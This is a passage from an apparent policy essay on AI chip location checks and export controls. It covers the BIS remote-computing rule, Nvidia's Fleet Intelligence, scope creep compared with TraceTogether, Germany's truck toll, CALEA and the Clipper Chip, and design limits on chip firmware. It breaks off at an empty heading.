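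An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries computing power above a set limit. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed the limit. The limit applies to the combined computing power of data centers that share work, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

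The duty can arise years after a sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data center can fall under it if the operator starts renting them to restricted customers. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when a customer uses the chips to train AI models for a restricted company.

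BIS took this step without new authority from Congress. It had previously advised cloud companies that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

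BIS also changed its reading of an older rule. In 2023 it had restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. Many companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese company would own or receive. BIS now says the restriction has always covered chips in third countries if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing power. Companies that relied on the earlier understanding may have been breaking the rule for three years, and BIS says violators should report themselves.

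The November rule is a separate policy from location checks. Commerce adopted it before any law required such checks, and enforces it through customer records. The new license requirement openly extends export controls, though it took effect before the public could comment. The new reading of the 2023 restriction comes much closer to creep, because it broadens what the restriction covers without changing the wording. BIS calls the new license requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. That description fits Koops's observation that function creep looks like steady growth along the same line, even when the system has started to do something different.

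The rule also gives BIS new reasons to want more than a chip's location. Exporters must now collect information about who owns a data center's customers, and if the data center won't provide enough of it, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation. BIS exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. To check that the exemption applies, an official would need to know what the chips were computing. Fleet Intelligence already records detailed readings of GPU activity, so BIS could easily request them.

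The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. A Chinese company can therefore rent computing power from a data center in Texas without triggering the requirement. This makes the distinction between foreign and domestic chips look harder to justify, and officials may next want to extend the rule to domestic chips.

### From data-center software to audit evidence

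Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the best example so far of scope creep in a location system. The company introduced the service as an optional tool to help data centers run their GPUs. Within a year, it had become a way for foreign neoclouds to give evidence to US export officials.

In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia hadn't said whether its requirement for official partners would extend beyond Southeast Asia. By the end of that month, Nvidia had announced a requirement for neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. No legislature or regulator voted on the expansion, and customers had no formal way to object.

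The example is imperfect because Nvidia announced the change publicly and reporters had discussed the software's use against smuggling from the beginning, so a customer who installed it in early 2026 could have guessed that its use might change. But the service's purpose did change, and each stage looked like a modest addition to the one before.

Nvidia has also moved toward regulating who uses its chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it has reportedly told cloud providers to limit Chinese customers to 49% of the computing they sell. This policy is separate for now because Fleet Intelligence identifies GPUs, not the people renting them. Nvidia could link the two by asking cloud companies to upload customer lists with their inventories.

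The software could not disable a GPU at launch, and Jacobs described this as a deliberate choice to prevent worries about kill switches. Nvidia has since made the service compulsory for more customers and given it a new purpose, but it still hasn't added the ability to disable GPUs, the change that would most alarm buyers of its chips.

### When controls get looser

Chip policy can loosen as well as tighten. In the November rule, Commerce formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The change did tighten one limit, because the older rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a license as the new threshold allows. But the United States abandoned a worldwide system that one administration had designed and published, before ever enforcing it.

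Lawmakers also made the Chip Security Act less demanding as they revised it, with longer deadlines and fewer duties for Commerce. Those revisions are evidence against the view that a proposal of this kind can only grow.

The likely explanation is that chipmakers were fighting costs they hadn't yet incurred. They could argue that the technology was unproven and would take years to build. Neither the Diffusion Rule nor the early drafts of the Act involved a location system that was already running, and adding a new use to a running system costs little. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, was running, and Nvidia expanded it during the same period.

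## What happened to earlier systems built for one purpose

Nvidia found a new use for Fleet Intelligence within a year, but one company's software is weak evidence of how governments behave. Governments have also introduced systems for one purpose and later wanted to use them for another, as with Singapore's contact-tracing app, Germany's truck toll and the US law on wiretap access. The results differed in each case. Critics of chip tracking also cite the Clipper Chip of 1993, which the US government abandoned before it was widely used.

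### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app, or small tokens carried instead, recorded which other devices had been close by. Officials said the data was for contact tracing only, and the government published the app's code to reassure people about privacy. Mothership (2021) reported that 78% of the population was taking part by early January 2021.

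On January 4, a member of Parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, answered in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that the Criminal Procedure Code already let police obtain any data, including TraceTogether's. According to Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, an officer need only consider computer data "necessary or desirable" for an investigation to order someone to hand it over. The app's privacy statement changed the same day. CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that Tan's answer contradicted lawmakers' earlier statements.

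A day later, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the program, told Parliament that police had already used the data once, in a murder investigation.

The police could use the app's data without any change to the system, because their power to obtain data was older than the app and covered whatever the app produced unless Parliament made an exception. On January 8, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government admitted that it had been wrong not to tell people this. But it argued that shutting the police out completely would be against the public interest, and promised a law to restrict their access instead.

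Parliament took up the bill on February 1 and passed it within days. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists seven categories of serious offense for which police could still use the data, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping and rape. Otherwise, public agencies could use identifiable data only for contact tracing, regardless of any other law. The maximum fine for an official who misused the data rose from S$5,000 to S$20,000, and the maximum prison term stayed at two years. Once the pandemic was over, agencies would have to stop collecting the data and delete what they had.

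People who had joined because of the original assurance ended up with less protection than officials had promised, but much more than they actually had on January 4. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, Gerald Giam, an opposition member who questioned Tan, discussed the risk that police access would discourage people from using the app. By February 1, more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token, but this doesn't show whether people were discouraged, since the count would include those who had since switched theirs off.

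Outsiders could use the published code to check what Singapore's app did, but not what police might do with the data afterwards. The same is true of the published code for Nvidia's AI chip agent. A purpose limit that bound only the Commerce Department could also leave the same gap as Singapore's, because an FBI agent with a subpoena could ask Nvidia for the location records.

### Germany's truck toll

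Germany began charging heavy trucks for using its motorways in January 2005. A device in the truck works out the route by satellite, and an operator called Toll Collect handles the billing. The records show each truck's license plate and where and when it used a toll road, and inspectors can also collect a photograph of the vehicle and the driver's name. This information would be useful to detectives, but the original law allowed officials to use it only to collect the toll and check that people had paid.

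In August 2003, before the toll had started, a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data despite that wording, in a case about a stolen container truck. The German parliament's research service explains in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005) that the court interpreted the restriction narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure. Büllesbach's *Datenschutz bei Toll Collect* (2003) describes how Toll Collect asked its regulator and the federal data protection commissioner whether it had to give data to the police. The commissioner proposed clearer wording, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence that prohibits transmitting, using or seizing the data under any other law.

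In 2005, the new sentence kept prosecutors from getting toll data while they were investigating a driver who had used a truck to kill someone. The research service concluded that parliament had left them no way around the ban, because a specific law overrides general ones such as the code of criminal procedure. It thought a total ban might raise constitutional doubts if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, but saw too little evidence that this was such a case. It also suggested that parliament consider adding the exceptions found in ordinary data protection law.

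Politicians repeatedly proposed giving police access to the toll data. At one point the federal interior minister was preparing a bill to lift the restriction. The civil-liberties group Humanistische Union objected in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll system only because of that restriction. The murder of an 18-year-old student led to another call for police access, which the group opposed in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*. Germany's justice ministers were still arguing about access in 2017. *Mautdaten* (2017), from the liberal party FDP, quotes the minister chairing their meeting, who said that using the data against crime would break a solemn promise made when the toll began.

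The ban on police use has lasted for more than 20 years, but parliament has loosened the broader limit on what toll data can be used for. In May 2021, the Bundestag's transport committee approved an exception for checks on cabotage, which is domestic haulage by a company from another EU country (*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur*, 2021). Such a company can generally make three domestic trips within seven days of an international delivery, and some drivers hide or falsify the paperwork that shows when they arrived. The exception meant the federal freight office could look up when and where a suspect truck had crossed the border. The committee also let officials use anonymized toll data for traffic management, such as planning truck parking.

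The cabotage exception covered one kind of regulatory offense, two data fields, and only the first and last toll sections of a truck's visit. It was due to end on December 31, 2025, because newer devices in the trucks would record the same information by then. Parliament did not extend it in that month's toll law, *Viertes Gesetz zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), and left the general ban unchanged. Someone worried about slippery slopes could fairly point out that an absolute rule had proved negotiable, but the exception did not grow, and its end date was tied to its purpose.

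Toll Collect's *Data protection* still describes the data as serving only for billing, which leaves out the cabotage checks and the traffic planning.

The toll itself started with trucks of 12 tonnes or more on motorways and now covers most trucks above 3.5 tonnes on all federal highways. The December 2025 law also prepared for drivers to pay through a smartphone app that reports to the operator every five to ten minutes during a trip. The government explained in *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung mautrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025) that the new data collection was significant enough to need an act of parliament, not just a regulation. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, by contrast, Commerce could add a new way of checking chips by regulation.

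### Wiretaps from telephones to broadband

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, when digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder. The act requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that officers with a surveillance order can intercept calls. Congress exempted private networks and "information services", a category that covered email and much of the early internet.

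Ten years later, people were making phone calls over the internet. Law enforcement agencies petitioned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and in 2005 the FCC ruled that CALEA also covered broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Universities, libraries and technology companies sued. The D.C. Circuit (2006), a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Affirms FCC CALEA Broadband Order* (2006) reports that the outcome surprised some observers.

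FCC commissioner Deborah Tate said the agency was "not expanding the reach of the statute" and that CALEA had to be read "in a technology-neutral manner", according to RCR Wireless News' *CALEA rules for broadband Internet seem headed back to the FCC*. BIS used similar language in November 2026 when it called its rule on remote computing a logical extension of existing controls.

Senator Patrick Leahy, the main sponsor of CALEA, disagreed with the FCC. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports that he considered the ruling contrary to Congress's intent because it stretched a law written for the telephone system of 1994 to cover the internet of 2006. Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented, wrote that the FCC "apparently forgot to read the words of the statute". His dissent in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* opens with a passage in which the Supreme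 Court says that an agency can't exceed its authority, however serious the problem it wants to address.

The FCC had a better case for covering internet calling than for covering broadband. CALEA let the FCC cover a service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, and even Edwards accepted at oral argument that internet calling had largely done so. The Chip Security Act's clause on similar products would give Commerce comparable freedom.

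There was little sign that the extension was urgently needed. The digital-rights group EFF, which opposed it, pointed out that courts had issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005, down from 12 in each of the two years before, and that the official report mentioned no difficulty carrying them out. The count could also have been low because investigators didn't request wiretaps they expected to fail. Still, the FCC gave companies one year to comply and refused to let them recover the cost of changing their networks.

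Some of CALEA's limits survived when the FCC extended the system's coverage. Private networks stayed exempt, which the American Council on Education welcomed, and police still needed legal authority for each wiretap. The system's purpose also stayed the same. The FCC acted in public, after a petition, and a court heard its opponents' challenge.

The two judges in the majority accepted the FCC's reading of the law because they found it reasonable. Courts gave agencies this kind of deference until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024, so an agency would have a harder time winning the same case today. Chip companies might not benefit, though, because the Supreme Court based its decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and that law's judicial review provisions don't apply to most export controls.

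### The Clipper Chip

The White House announced the Clipper Chip in April 1993. It would encrypt phone calls using a method that the National Security Agency had designed and kept secret. Each chip had a key that could unlock its calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. Private companies didn't have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it a standard.

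Few people wanted the Clipper chip. Buyers could get encryption, including free software, without a government key. Security experts warned that criminals might also find a way to use the built-in access. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access. The government gave up on the program within a few years.

Critics of the Chip Security Act say it would repeat the Clipper Chip's mistakes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the two differ in at least three ways:

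- The Clipper Chip was new hardware, while location checks could come in a software update.
- Clipper existed to let the government read private communications, while location software can't see what a chip is computing.
- Clipper was a classified program with a secret algorithm, while companies would run the location checks openly and Congress would get unclassified reports.

The most important difference is in what the government could see, and it is a good answer for pings. Software that also records GPU activity, such as Fleet Intelligence, falls somewhere in between. The point about transparency holds for the ping method, but the June text also lets Commerce collect location and user data directly.

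A software update is cheaper and less risky for the buyer than a new chip, but it does little to prevent scope creep because it is easier to change later. Changing what the Clipper Chip did would have required making a different chip, while Nvidia can release a new version of its software agent at any time.

The Action Fund could have added a stronger argument. Under the Clipper scheme, the government held the secret keys, so anyone who stole them could listen to calls. A landmark server needs only a GPU's public key, which is useless to a thief. Licenses to run are closer to Clipper because somebody would have to keep the secret key that signs them, and a thief who copied that key could run smuggled chips indefinitely.

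Clipper is poor evidence for or against scope creep, because government access was its announced purpose from the start and it was never widely used. It does show that a government can lose a debate over a built-in capability when buyers have an alternative and the debate takes place before most of the devices are made.

### Why some limits held

| System | Limit at the start | Who wanted more | Result | Who decided |
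|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Official assurance | Police, who already had the power | Police use only for seven categories of serious crime | Parliament |
| German truck toll | Statute | Police and interior ministers | No police access, but a temporary exception for haulage rules | Parliament |
| CALEA | Statute with exemptions | Law enforcement agencies | Extension to broadband and internet calls | A regulator, then a court |
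| Clipper Chip | Legal authority needed to obtain keys | Nobody, since access was the purpose | Abandonment | The White House, after poor sales |

Statutes limited later uses of these systems better than promises did, but a statute alone wasn't enough. The first German toll law restricted the data to toll purposes, yet a local court still ordered seizure of the data. The ban became reliable once parliament ruled out access under any other law. Singapore's 2021 restrictions also override other laws. CALEA was a statute too, but the FCC could interpret its exemptions. The June text of the Chip Security Act is closer to CALEA than to the German toll law, since it leaves key terms for Commerce to define and has no clause barring other agencies from accessing the data.

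The toll and TraceTogether disputes were about records that already existed, and the demand for access usually followed a terrible crime that the records might help solve. Something similar could happen with chips if, for example, investigators traced a destructive cyberattack to a group of rented GPUs and wanted to use Commerce's register to find the data center. A ban on such uses would be much easier to defend then if it were already law than if Congress were still debating it.

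CALEA shows that systems can be expanded even when doing so is expensive. Companies objected to having to change their networks, but they lost. The cost didn't deter the agencies that wanted the extension because they weren't paying it. Congress might likewise be less deterred by the cost of licenses to run if Nvidia and AMD had to develop them.

The outcome also depended on who could make the change and how visibly. German ministers who wanted police access had to persuade parliament, and for two decades they failed. The FCC needed only a majority of its own commissioners and a court willing to defer to them. Singapore's parliament could legislate within days, which helped people in this case, but it could have acted against their interests just as quickly.

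The people affected had different amounts of political influence. TraceTogether covered most of Singapore's voters, and the government changed course within a week of the disclosure. The German exception for cabotage affected haulage companies from other EU countries, whose owners mostly can't vote in Germany. Parties that supported it presented it as a way to protect honest companies from unfair competition. Operators of exported AI chips are in much the same position as those foreign haulers, although Nvidia is sometimes their ally in Washington.

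### The systems nobody writes about

These examples can't show how often single-purpose systems expand, because they were chosen to include both limits that held and limits that failed. A longer list of famous cases wouldn't show this either, because journalists and scholars write about databases that governments put to new uses, and rarely about those that do the same job for 30 years.

The effect on a literature search can be large. Suppose governments have built 100 single-purpose systems and 20 of them expanded. If scholars have written about 18 of those 20 but only eight of the other 80, a reader will find case studies of 26 systems, 69% of which expanded, even though only 20% of all the systems did.

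There is also a bias in the other direction, because some systems that seem never to have expanded may have done so without the public finding out. Singapore's police had used TraceTogether data in a murder case before the public knew they could, and this came out because members of Parliament asked.

It is also hard to tell which protection limited the use of the German toll data. Besides a strict statute, Germany had a data protection commissioner who intervened early, a toll operator that questioned the first court order, and a constitutional right to control one's personal data. The United States has no close equivalent of that right, and records about a company's GPUs would often not count as personal data anyway. Copying the German statute's wording into the Chip Security Act might therefore give less protection than the statute has given German truck drivers.

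A fairer test would start with a list of every location-tracking requirement that a few governments adopted in, say, the 2000s, including routine ones such as trackers on fishing boats. Researchers would record each system's original stated purpose and legal limits, then find out what officials were using it for 10 and 20 years later.

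## Technical limits, and why foreign buyers may doubt legal ones

Congress, courts and agencies can loosen a legal limit on location checks. A technical limit could last longer, because somebody would have to build something new to get past it. Volokh's example was a city that buys cameras incompatible with face recognition. Designers of a location system have several similar options.

### Limits that designers could build in

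| Design choice | Expansion it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Report only whether a chip is in an approved region | Mapping where companies keep their chips | Questions about more or smaller regions |
| Give the checking software no access to workload data | Monitoring what a chip computes | Collecting that data with other software |
| Use a key that signs only location replies | Linking location results to a chip's other records | Adding another key |
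| Have independent organizations run the landmarks | Quiet sharing with other agencies | Court orders and pressure on the operators |
| Publish the code | Hidden changes to what a chip reports | Anything officials do with the data afterwards |
| Delete results quickly | New uses of old records | New uses of current ones |
| Log updates and searches publicly | Secret changes | Open ones |

None of these choices would stop Commerce from adding countries, since that would use the system as designed.

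A yes-or-no answer about whether a chip is in a region reveals less than its coordinates, but only if the region stays the same. An official who could ask about any region might start with one half of Malaysia, then keep halving the area that contains the chip. Seven questions would narrow the country's 330,000 square kilometers to about 2,600, roughly the size of Luxembourg. Landmark software with a fixed, published list of regions would prevent this. The landmarks must still measure exact reply times, so their operator would have to keep those from officials.

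In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress calls delay-based checks fully privacy preserving because they place a chip only within tens to hundreds of miles. That seems too strong, because few buildings in such an area can house 10,000 GPUs, and anyone with a map of data centers could often guess the right one.

Keeping workload data out of the location system is easier. Avellar and Grunewald describe ping firmware with a "limited interface" to the rest of the chip. If that interface carries only challenges and signed replies, the chipmaker would have to redesign the interface before the location system could report what a chip was computing. Fleet Intelligence has no such barrier, because one agent collects inventory details and activity readings.

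Using a separate key for location checks would make it harder to link a GPU's location records to its customers' attestation reports. If the GPU used the same key for both, someone with both sets of records could match them. With two keys, they would also need a table linking the keys, which the manufacturer could consult only when a chip failed a check.

Short retention could deprive investigators of useful evidence, such as old location results that might have helped the Megaspeed investigation. Owners also need the raw times to challenge a mistaken verdict. One compromise would be to delete passing results after 30 days, keep failing results until someone resolves them, and give the owner a copy of everything.

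Some of these technical limits are still being researched. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how to keep the protected parts of chips from enabling "unnecessarily-broad surveillance". It also mentions a use that many customers would welcome: checking that a cloud company processes their data where the law requires.

### Can a missing capability creep?

Ping software can report a chip's location without being able to switch the chip off. Supporters find this reassuring because nobody can misuse a function that doesn't exist. That protection may not last after the sale, because the manufacturer can change much of what a GPU does through a firmware update.

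*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how an update could add a license to run:

1. The manufacturer writes firmware that requires a valid license, and signs it.
2. The owner installs it.
3. Whenever the chip starts, a feature called Secure Boot checks the manufacturer's signature, so a copy with the license check removed won't run.
4. The owner advances a version counter in the chip, called a ratchet. The chip then rejects older firmware, even though the manufacturer signed that too.

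A firmware update could add a license function in 2028 to a chip sold without one in 2026, and the chip's owner couldn't go back to the old firmware.

The second step is the difficult one because, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, operators can refuse to install restrictions they don't want. A smuggler certainly would refuse, but an honest cloud company in Johor might have little choice, for example if the manufacturer combined the license check with a fix for a serious security flaw, or refused to sell it more GPUs without the update. The control would then reach honest owners' existing chips before smuggled ones. New chips could leave the factory with the license check installed and the ratchet already advanced.

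Leaving out a capability is still worthwhile because it makes expansion slower and more visible, and gives owners a chance to refuse. But it does nothing against expansions that need no new firmware, such as Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### Who signs the updates

Secure Boot prevents both BIS and the owner from running firmware on a GPU unless Nvidia signed it. But the US government could use a law or license condition to leave Nvidia little choice about what to sign. A foreign buyer therefore has to trust both Nvidia and whoever governs the United States over the life of the chip.

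The chip could require several parties to sign each update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a simple procedure: the chip holds each approver's public key and checks the update's signatures against those keys. A location system might require signatures from Nvidia and from a testing laboratory that buyers had chosen. No one could then use an update to make the chip require a license to run unless the laboratory agreed, but the laboratory could also delay an urgent security fix.

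Outsiders would also want to know what Nvidia had signed. Nvidia can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that it has *not* signed some secret update is much harder and would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. If the chip instead rejected any update that didn't appear in a public log, Nvidia couldn't quietly send special firmware to one customer.

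More ambitious proposals would divide control among governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing AI chips in a tamper-proof case with a small processor that can enforce rules about their use. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set those rules. In one configuration, from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), every approving state has to sign a change, and each version of the firmware expires after perhaps three months unless a majority extends it.

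The firmware expiry date makes sense for a treaty because it keeps everyone on the latest rules. It would be a mistake for location checks, because if chips stopped working when their firmware expired, the update system would become a license to run them. A location system can let owners choose when to update, since a chip that no longer responds correctly will show up as a failure anyway.

### What a permanent limit would cost

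Engineers could put the location function in circuits or read-only memory that no update can alter. This would prevent anyone from expanding the function later, but also from repairing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after production. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

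Such flaws are common enough to plan for. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and for verifying hardware. If a flaw affected only the location function, the GPU would still compute, so no one would have to replace it. But officials would have to stop trusting its location results and rely on inspections until the owner bought new chips.

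Freezing the location function also wouldn't stop the manufacturer from requiring a license to run the chip, because it could add that requirement elsewhere in the firmware. To rule this out, the manufacturer would have to freeze all the firmware that can stop or slow the chip, and few buyers would want a GPU with that firmware frozen.

A separate device in the data center, like the module that Representative Foster describes, avoids some of this trade-off. It would be much cheaper to replace than the GPUs. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival governments could agree on a simple, open-source design for monitoring devices, scan the finished devices to confirm that nothing has been added, and physically restrict what they can transmit. If such a device could only exchange challenges and replies with the GPUs, no update could turn it into a kill switch. *Mechanisms to Verify International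 Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years of preparation.

### A new point of attack

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that required location checks would make chips less secure. Companies would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where military or government systems are or, in the worst case, disable them. Flaws would remain in older chips, adding to the work of security teams that already struggle with outdated products. The center also expects the extra components and processing to slow the chips down.

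Supporters reply that most of the technology needed already exists. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* points out that ping-based checks use existing security features, and that chips already transmit a lot of data about temperature and power use.

This is a good answer to the complaint about performance, since a chip that answered 100 challenges a day at 5 ms per signature would need only half a second a day. It is weaker on security. Existing features aren't necessarily robust, and security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Attestation and telemetry are also mostly optional for owners today. Under a mandate, data centers that now keep outsiders away from their GPUs would have to allow a connection to the landmarks, and an owner who learned of a flaw couldn't simply turn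 the checks off.

The added risk depends on what the channel can carry. Software that accepts only a short random number and returns only a signature gives an attacker little to exploit. A monitoring agent with many functions is a larger target, and a license system is worse, because someone who broke it might stop thousands of chips at once. The center's most alarming scenario applies much more to a kill switch than to a location ping.

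The register of where the world's AI chips are may need more protection than the chips themselves. It would be useful to a foreign intelligence service or a saboteur, and someone could steal it without breaking into any GPUs.

### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the US government let the company resume selling its H20 chip there. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. It cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, and it mentioned that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports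 that the news drew wide attention on Chinese social media.

Nvidia denied having any backdoors. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company objected to permanent controls in hardware, but not to optional software that customers run with their "knowledge and consent".

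Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when Nvidia launched it, but it fits less well now that foreign neoclouds have to install it.

When the regulator cited the lawmakers' demands, the Chip Security Act had not advanced in Congress, and nobody had required a location check on any chip. The H20 was a legal export to China, so there was no smuggling for a check to detect. A government looking for a reason to distrust American chips could find one in a bill that had not become law.

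### Did the fears change what China bought?

Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent a range of companies notices discouraging purchases, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. In January 2026, Beijing restricted purchases of the more powerful H200 to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists possible motives, including security, support for Chinese chipmakers and leverage in trade talks. Li's *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* (2026) reported that by July, Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic suppliers.

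Chinese companies still seem eager for Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Some of that demand may be exaggerated, since Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they requested, which gives buyers a reason to request more than they need. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* reports very large purchases of chips that the export controls allow. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity in November, when the Megaspeed scandal made tighter US rules look likely.

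Most likely, security fears gave Beijing a reason, or an excuse, to steer buyers away from Nvidia, while the companies worried more about losing access. None of this evidence separates fear of tracking from industrial policy or from the US export controls, which Huang blames for nearly eliminating Nvidia's share of China's AI data center market.

The effect on buyers in countries such as Malaysia matters more than the effect in China, because the checks are mainly for chips in those countries. Buyers there have less reason to see the United States as an enemy, but so far there is little evidence about how they will react. Transformer describes the fear that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Huawei, but adds that Chinese competitors are still far behind in quality and scale.

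### A promise the buyer can't enforce

Suppose a cloud company in Johor reads the Chip Security Act and finds it acceptable. Congress may amend the Act and BIS may change the regulations during the years the company owns its GPUs. The company can't vote in US elections, and it would have trouble suing because the usual rights to challenge a regulation mostly don't apply to export controls. It can read new regulations, but not the conditions in other companies' licenses or requests between US agencies.

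Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. Even if the US government sincerely promises to keep the checks narrow, it has less reason to keep that promise once the buyer has paid for the chips, and the buyer knows this in advance. A recent example is the November 2026 rule on remote computing, which can apply to chips already in a data center.

A dispute over email shows how a change in US law can affect foreign customers. In 2013, US authorities sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't cover them. Before the Supreme Court could rule on the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities, with the proper legal process, obtain data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever the companies store it. Customers who had relied on storage in Ireland to keep their data out of reach of US warrants lost that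 protection.

European governments now act on this risk without waiting for evidence of abuse. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* reports that Switzerland stepped back from using Amazon's cloud for its national digital identity. The Netherlands blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying a Dutch firm that supports the country's login system for public services. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* reports that the Dutch government reaffirmed its decision in October 2026, although there is no public evidence that US authorities had sought the data.

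These cases are better evidence than the H20 dispute that friendly governments care about what the United States *could* do, but they probably overstate the effect on chip sales. Identity records are far more sensitive than a GPU's location, and a European government can choose other cloud companies, while a buyer who wants the best AI chips has few alternatives to American ones. The buyer's main threat, to buy elsewhere next time, is therefore weak. The threat will grow as Huawei improves, so the US government has some reason to offer firmer guarantees before that happens.

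### More exports in return for checks

Location checks could also help American chipmakers sell more. If BIS can't tell which buyers in a country are smuggling, it may restrict all of them. The Center for AI Safety argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports without accepting more diversion, and that buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese chips.

Burga proposed a version of this in 2025. At the time, a license exception would have let each company in many countries receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million. Burga wanted to cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. A company in Thailand could then have bought about $5 million worth of ordinary chips a year, or $42.5 million worth of chips with those features.

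In 2016, BIS set a precedent by exempting sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The large US cloud companies now advertise services that meet that standard.

Burga acknowledges that his plan would not have increased exports compared with the rules at the time. It would have made ordinary chips harder to export to make verifiable ones look better. Buyers would gain only if BIS relaxed a restriction that already applied to them, such as the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia. BIS could do this by promising faster approval for chips that answer pings.

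The buyer would have to believe that promise too. In its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, BIS offered a form of advance approval to data center companies that could show their chips hadn't left the approved country, and named delay-based checks as one way to show this. The government later abandoned the rule, so a company that had invested in location checks to qualify would have received nothing for them.

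The trade argument could also lead to broader controls. Under Burga's draft rule, a chip could qualify by proving its location or, starting ten months after publication, by having features that sharply reduce its performance, for instance when someone revokes its operating license. If BIS rewarded stronger controls with higher sales limits, chipmakers would have a commercial reason to build the kill switches that Nvidia campaigned against.

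### Sharing control

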